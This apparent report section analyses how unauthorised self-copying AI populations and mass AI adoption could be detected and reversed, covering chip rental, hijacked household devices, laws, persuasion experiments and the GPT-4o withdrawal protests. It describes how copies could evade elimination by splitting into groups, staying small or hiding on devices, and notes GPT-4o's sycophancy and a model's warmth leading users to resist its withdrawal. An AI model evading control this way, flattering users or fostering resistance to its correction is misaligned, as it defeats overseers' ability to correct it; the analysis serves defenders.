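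On the pessimistic view, a population of roughly human-level copies could survive even a concerted effort to eliminate it. Powerful chips are already spread around the world, and many people who sell or rent them ask few questions. Controls would have to work in every country, since copies could go wherever enforcement was weakest. Copies could also run in many separate groups, so finding one group wouldn't lead to the others. Police have had trouble eliminating human hacker networks for similar reasons.

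Pessimists add that an AI operation without human staff would be harder to trace than a company, because employees draw wages, talk to friends and sometimes report their employer, and investigators can question them. However, an operation without people would also have nobody to sign a contract or meet the bank when it asks to see the owner. If it recruited a person to do these things, investigators would have someone to find.

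The two sides disagree less than it seems, because pessimists generally accept that the world could keep such copies to a small share of its chips. Ten eight-chip machines could plausibly go unnoticed, since they draw about 100 kilowatts, as much as 80 American homes, and cost about $5,300 a day to rent. The population in the earlier example stopped growing at 74,000 machines. Those would cost $39 million a day and draw about 740 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor, so the customer renting them could not stay anonymous for long.

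A small surviving population would matter more if governments decided to slow AI development. Copies that could improve themselves might then catch up with the companies, which they otherwise couldn't do with so few chips. Optimists answer that governments that can enforce a slowdown could also restrict chips for unauthorised copies. This is probably right about large populations but less convincing about small ones, because governments would enforce a slowdown mainly through companies that have offices and employees.

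### Devices whose owners notice nothing

A copy on an occupied device signs no contract and pays no rent, so most of the records in the first table don't exist. The remaining traces are a slower device, extra electricity use and unusual network traffic. Data centres usually pay someone to look for these. In a home, a television box that draws five extra watts all year adds about $7 to the electricity bill, and the owner is unlikely to investigate.

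Three other parties could act. The manufacturer can send an update that fixes the weakness. This is the fastest remedy because it reaches every device at once, but makers of cheap off-brand boxes often stop providing updates or never start. An internet provider can see unusual traffic and warn the customer or block the connection. The police can seize a server that directs the devices, like the one in Anthropic's simulation, but this works only if the population depends on such a server.

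An owner who discovers a copy on a device can remove it by unplugging or resetting the device, but another copy may soon replace it if the weakness is still there. Built-in security, such as a unique password and automatic updates, doesn't depend on the owner noticing anything.

### What the law requires

Few of the laws relevant to these defences are about self-copying AI. The table lists the laws' main requirements as of late 2026.

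| Defence | US | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting weights | No general federal requirement; California makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights | Developers of the most capable models must secure them, under the AI Act | Voluntary commitments by developers |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Only as a condition of some chip licences | No general requirement | No general requirement |
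| Payment controls | Banks and crypto exchanges must identify customers and report suspicious activity | Same | Same |
| Shutdown by the provider | Contract terms and court orders | Contract terms and court orders; hosts must also handle reports of illegal content | Contract terms and court orders |
| Tracking large chip purchases | Export licences, some of which depend on who will use the chips remotely | Export licences for some advanced chips | Export licences for some advanced chips |
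| Security of household devices | No general federal requirement; California requires reasonable security features | Makers must report weaknesses that attackers are using; most other duties start in December 2027 | Ban on easily guessable default passwords since April 2024 |

Payment controls are the most uniform, because governments have coordinated them for decades to fight money laundering. Identity checks at cloud providers are the weakest, although a copy that pays for its own computing can't run until a provider accepts it as a customer. California's law on household devices has applied since January 2020, four years longer than the UK's. The UK also requires makers to say how long they will provide security updates, while the EU will require them to provide updates, usually for at least five years.

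Breaking into computers is a crime in all three jurisdictions, which helps prosecutors act against a person who deliberately releases a self-copying system. If nobody released it on purpose, they may find no one to charge, though victims might still sue the developer.

### How quickly somebody has to act

A population of AI copies shrinks when defenders remove copies faster than new ones start. If the population would otherwise grow at a rate of g per day, this happens when the average copy lasts less than 1/g days, or about 1.44 doubling times.

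| Case | Doubling time | Population shrinks if the average copy lasts less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented machines that each earn $600 a day | 35 days | 50 days |
| Rented machines that each earn $800 a day | 9 days | 13 days |
| Household devices, by Zhou and Freeman's estimate | 3 days | 4.3 days |
| Worm on a deliberately vulnerable network | 1.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Staged chain of prepared servers | 54 minutes | 78 minutes |

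The July incident gives a rough idea of how fast defenders are. Hugging Face needed about two days to cut the agents off, and OpenAI's alert came after nearly eight days. Either delay would be short enough for both kinds of rented machine, but eight days would be too slow for household devices, and two days would barely be enough against the worm. The comparison is loose, because both companies have security teams and each was dealing with one large intrusion, whereas a spreading population would involve many small ones. Defenders would also get faster once they knew what to look for.

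The table has no row for copies inside a developer's systems because, unless they learn to start more copies themselves, their number grows only when the company starts more. Household devices are the hardest case because owners who don't know that anything is wrong could take months to act. Only a manufacturer that can still update its devices remotely could realistically meet the 4.3-day limit.

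## What adoption leaves behind and where it can be reversed

An AI system's users are much easier to count than its unauthorised copies. The company that serves them has their accounts and often announces the total, organisations sign contracts, and enthusiasts post about their favourite model. But these records show only that people use the system, not whether its dispositions are changing what they do. Someone a chatbot has steered can come back often, rate its answers highly and renew the subscription, exactly as a satisfied customer would.

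OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users and agree with almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that some expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off, but it released the update because users in small-scale trials had seemed to like it. The public noticed quickly because the change was sudden and the flattery absurd. If the tendency had been slight and present from the start, users would have had nothing to compare it with.

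A company could look for such tendencies by giving two models to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what the users do next. Suppose half of all people would normally accept a certain kind of job offer, and one model raises that to 51%. If a hundred million people asked that model for advice about such an offer, it would change a million decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 39,000 people in each group. To detect a shift of 0.1 percentage points, it would need about 3.9 million in each group.

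ChatGPT has enough users for both tests, but only OpenAI can assign those users to models. Even OpenAI rarely learns whether somebody took the job. Outsiders can compare several models' answers to the same questions, which can reveal a tendency but not how many people acted on it.

### Four months of AI comments on Reddit

People may not notice that they are talking to an AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue against their views. Willison (2025) describes the forum as popular and well moderated in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts made more than a thousand comments. They posed as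 a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after collecting their data, and the moderators told everyone else on 26 April 2025. No member of the forum had exposed it. Reddit's automated filters had reportedly caught some of the accounts, but nobody had connected them. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the study, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

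Once people knew about the experiment, Reddit banned all the accounts within days and announced legal demands, but the experiment was already over. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication.

The researchers directed all of this. They chose the forum and the purpose, and by their own account they read every comment to check that it wasn't harmful. The case therefore shows how long AI-written persuasion can go unrecognised, but it isn't evidence that an AI system tried to persuade anyone on its own initiative.

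### Campaigns that OpenAI found among its own users

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. People directed these campaigns too, and used ChatGPT for parts of the work.

The Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented person. The centre's local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for and did much of its research themselves, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact Category 5, the highest rating of any campaign it has disrupted, according to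 Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the US and Iran in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The articles OpenAI identified appeared over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026. The operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention.

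OpenAI could see plans that readers couldn't because the operators had typed them into ChatGPT. The Russians used it mostly to write reports to a superior. Those reports gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. If the operators had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have had the record.

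This detection method also depends on a person asking for propaganda. If a model nudged users towards a view unprompted, the logs would contain ordinary questions and slightly slanted answers, and an investigator would have to know which slant to look for.

The chatbot personas that spread in 2025 were easier to find. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* documented them without access to company logs, because users were posting on Reddit on their personas' behalf. An AI system that spreads through human advocates can't hide them very well, because they have to speak up to recruit others.

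### Who can reverse adoption

The developer has the most direct control because it can retrain a model, change its instructions or replace it for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering update. A government can sometimes force the developer to act. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it changed its privacy notices and added an age check.

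Platforms can slow an AI's adoption by banning accounts, as Reddit did, or by excluding a whole service, but they mostly use this power when it suits their business. In January 2026 Meta barred other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp, where OpenAI says more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT. Italian and EU competition authorities objected because Meta has its own chatbot.

Before an organisation adopts an AI system, it can make the decision easier to reverse. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to write AI contracts that protect them from dependence on one supplier, for example by making sure they can take their data elsewhere. A contract could also require notice before the supplier changes the underlying model. These terms are easy to get while several suppliers are competing for the contract, but may be impossible to get two years later,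 when the staff who did the work by hand have left.

Individuals can similarly limit the authority they delegate by capping what an agent may spend or requiring approval for each action. But approving thirty requests a day at ten seconds each takes about 30 hours a year, so many users will stop checking. Permissions that expired every three months would need only four decisions a year, and an agent whose owner had forgotten about it would lose its access. Expiry wouldn't prevent a bad decision between renewals.

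### What disclosure laws require

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | In force | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU (AI Act, Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026 | Tell people they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious; mark AI-generated content; label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
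| New York | Since 5 November 2025 | Companion chatbots must remind users that they are not human at the start and every three hours, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide |
| California | Since 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots must identify themselves as AI if users could mistake them for people, remind minors every three hours, and have a suicide procedure; injured users can sue |
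| Washington and Oregon | From 1 January 2027 | Similar notices, and limits on techniques that keep minors engaged |

The EU gave systems already on the market a few extra months to add machine-readable marks. Companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty to label text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Zurich researchers read every comment before posting it, so a similar project in the EU might try to use that exception. However, the separate duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI could still apply.

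Disclosure rules mainly affect companies that want to obey the law, and the operators of covert campaigns already break several laws. The rules also do little about influence that people accept knowingly. GPT-4o's most devoted users knew it was an AI, and labels don't seem to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. The limits in Washington and Oregon go further because they cover how a chatbot behaves, such as whether it makes a child feel guilty for ending a conversation. They come closest to regulating a disposition, but they protect only minors.

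### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

GPT-4o is the best test so far of whether adoption leads people to resist intervention. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from most users' menus without a transition period.

Thousands of users protested within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the following week. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user had named their chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most users thought. The reaction extended beyond English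 speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese commenter who described the old model as "a friend of my heart".

Lai also found that the way OpenAI removed the model mattered. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but they weren't clearly more likely to express grief. So some of the anger was about a company taking away something people had paid for, which could happen with any product.

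OpenAI gave in within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying users soon had GPT-4o back. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. In September, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched to another model during emotional conversations, even when they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed this, called it a safety measure and continued despite a new petition.

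On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and OpenAI considered its newer models warm and customisable enough to replace it. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users that month, so 0.1% was at most about 900,000 people. GPT-4o's supporters called the figure misleading, because free users couldn't choose the model and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5.

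The second protest produced more posts than the first. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, in 38 languages and from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement and then gradually declined. More people had been using GPT-4o in August, when it was still the default, so the number of posts was a poor guide to how many people the change affected.

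This time OpenAI didn't give in. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). By October, the main petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, fewer than 4,000 of them added since the surge early in the year. A second petition, which asked OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research, had 472. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October.

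Companies that use GPT-4o in their own software had much longer to adapt. OpenAI left it available through its programming interface in February, and the earliest version wasn't due to be removed until 23 October. According to a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the rest will go on 14 January 2027, eleven months after ordinary users lost access. This fits the earlier point that integration makes adoption slow to undo. But the version closest to the one in ChatGPT was removed from the interface on 17 February, so people who missed that version couldn't get it back through the interface.

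### Whether attached users can stop a withdrawal

The protests of August 2025 kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another 190 days, though OpenAI had reasons to want it gone sooner. Families had begun suing the company over the chatbot's effects on users, and seven more lawsuits in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions in long conversations. Wu recounts that an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" that month and hoped it would die soon. The delay supports a researcher's warning, cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), that a model good at emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal.

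However, the protesters won only when giving in was cheap. In August, OpenAI just had to keep an existing model running for paying customers who might otherwise have cancelled. In February, the remaining users were a small minority, and the company had little to lose by disappointing them. Adoption did create people who resisted, but far too few to stop a determined company.

GPT-4o's dispositions also contributed to the protests. Although OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as its most advanced model, many users still wanted GPT-4o for its warmth. People who had built GPT-4o into their work might have objected to any replacement, but those who mourned it as a companion probably wouldn't have mourned an equally capable model with a colder manner.

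GPT-4o's manner may have outlasted the model. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The campaigners may therefore have influenced the successors more than they influenced GPT-4o's retirement, and this effect would reach everyone who uses ChatGPT, not just the 0.1%.

The pattern has since recurred in a milder form. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that when OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some of its users called the change painful and considered GPT-6.2 worse. Companies can reduce this resistance at little cost. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, and storing a terabyte in the cloud costs about $25 a month. Anthropic also still lets paying users talk to Claude Opus 3, which it retired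 in January 2026.

None of this tests how people would react to losing an agent that pays their bills and answers their email. They would have practical as well as emotional reasons to resist, and employers and suppliers might resist too.

### When the public turns against AI

Adoption also creates opponents, including people who never chose to use AI. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but the result doesn't show how many votes AI changed, because both parties had campaigned on the issue.

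Some of the opposition online has been fake. OpenAI found accounts linked to China campaigning against American data centres by exploiting existing worries about energy prices, but it found no evidence that their messages had spread much beyond the campaign itself. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this subject, but its finding suggests that the opposition is mostly genuine.

Unlike the GPT-4o protests, political opposition can lead to laws that restrict every company at once, including those that profit from their users' attachment. Limits on data centres would slow copying as well as adoption. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and a law could easily take another year or more to pass and come into force. It would probably address jobs, energy and children rather than a model's hidden tendencies, because voters can see their electricity bills but not a slight bias in a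 chatbot's advice. People can also vote against AI companies and keep using ChatGPT.

### The two routes stage by stage

The table compares the stages at which somebody could notice and stop each kind of spread.

| Stage | How visible it is | Who can intervene | Main cost | Whether they would want to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying: obtaining the weights | Logs at the developer; nothing unusual if the weights are open | Developer, before release or theft | Security, slower research | Yes, if the model is closed |
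| Copying: renting machines | Contracts and payments that look like ordinary business | Cloud provider, bank, sales platform | Losing a customer | Usually, once they suspect something |
| Copying: occupying devices | Hardly visible in homes | Owner, manufacturer, internet provider, sometimes police | Small per device, large in total | Yes, but many don't know or don't bother |
| Adoption: first use | Public user counts | Developer, platforms, governments | Lost revenue and a useful service | Rarely |
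| Adoption: following advice | Hardly visible | User, or developer by retraining | Research that needs the developer's data | Only if somebody shows harm |
| Adoption: access and decisions | Visible to the user and the company | User, employer, bank, developer | Time spent on checking | Often only after a mistake |
| Adoption: dependence in institutions | Contracts and audits | The organisation, its supplier, regulators | Months or years of rebuilding | Seldom |
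| Adoption: advocacy | Public posts and petitions | Developer, platforms | Angry customers | The developer perhaps, the advocates no |

Nearly everyone who can intervene against copying would want to, but they have to find the copies in time. Somebody can intervene at every stage of adoption, and the first stage is public, but most of those people would have to give up something they like or profit from. The two stages that are hardest to see are copies running on household devices and advice that people quietly follow, and they differ in scale. Two million television boxes could run about 133,000 slow copies, whereas a popular chatbot advises hundreds of millions of people.

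The developer of a commercial AI system can also withdraw it from every user on the same day, which no one can do with unauthorised copies. OpenAI has shown that it can do this even when users object. This safeguard fails if the developer benefits from the tendency that needs correcting or doesn't know about it.

Withdrawing a model also fails if its weights become public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own imitations of GPT-4o before its retirement. The campaign's main request is now for the original weights. If OpenAI released them, nobody could withdraw the model again. If the model fits on one eight-chip machine, running it continuously for a year at October's price would cost about $192,000, or $8 for each person who signed the petition.
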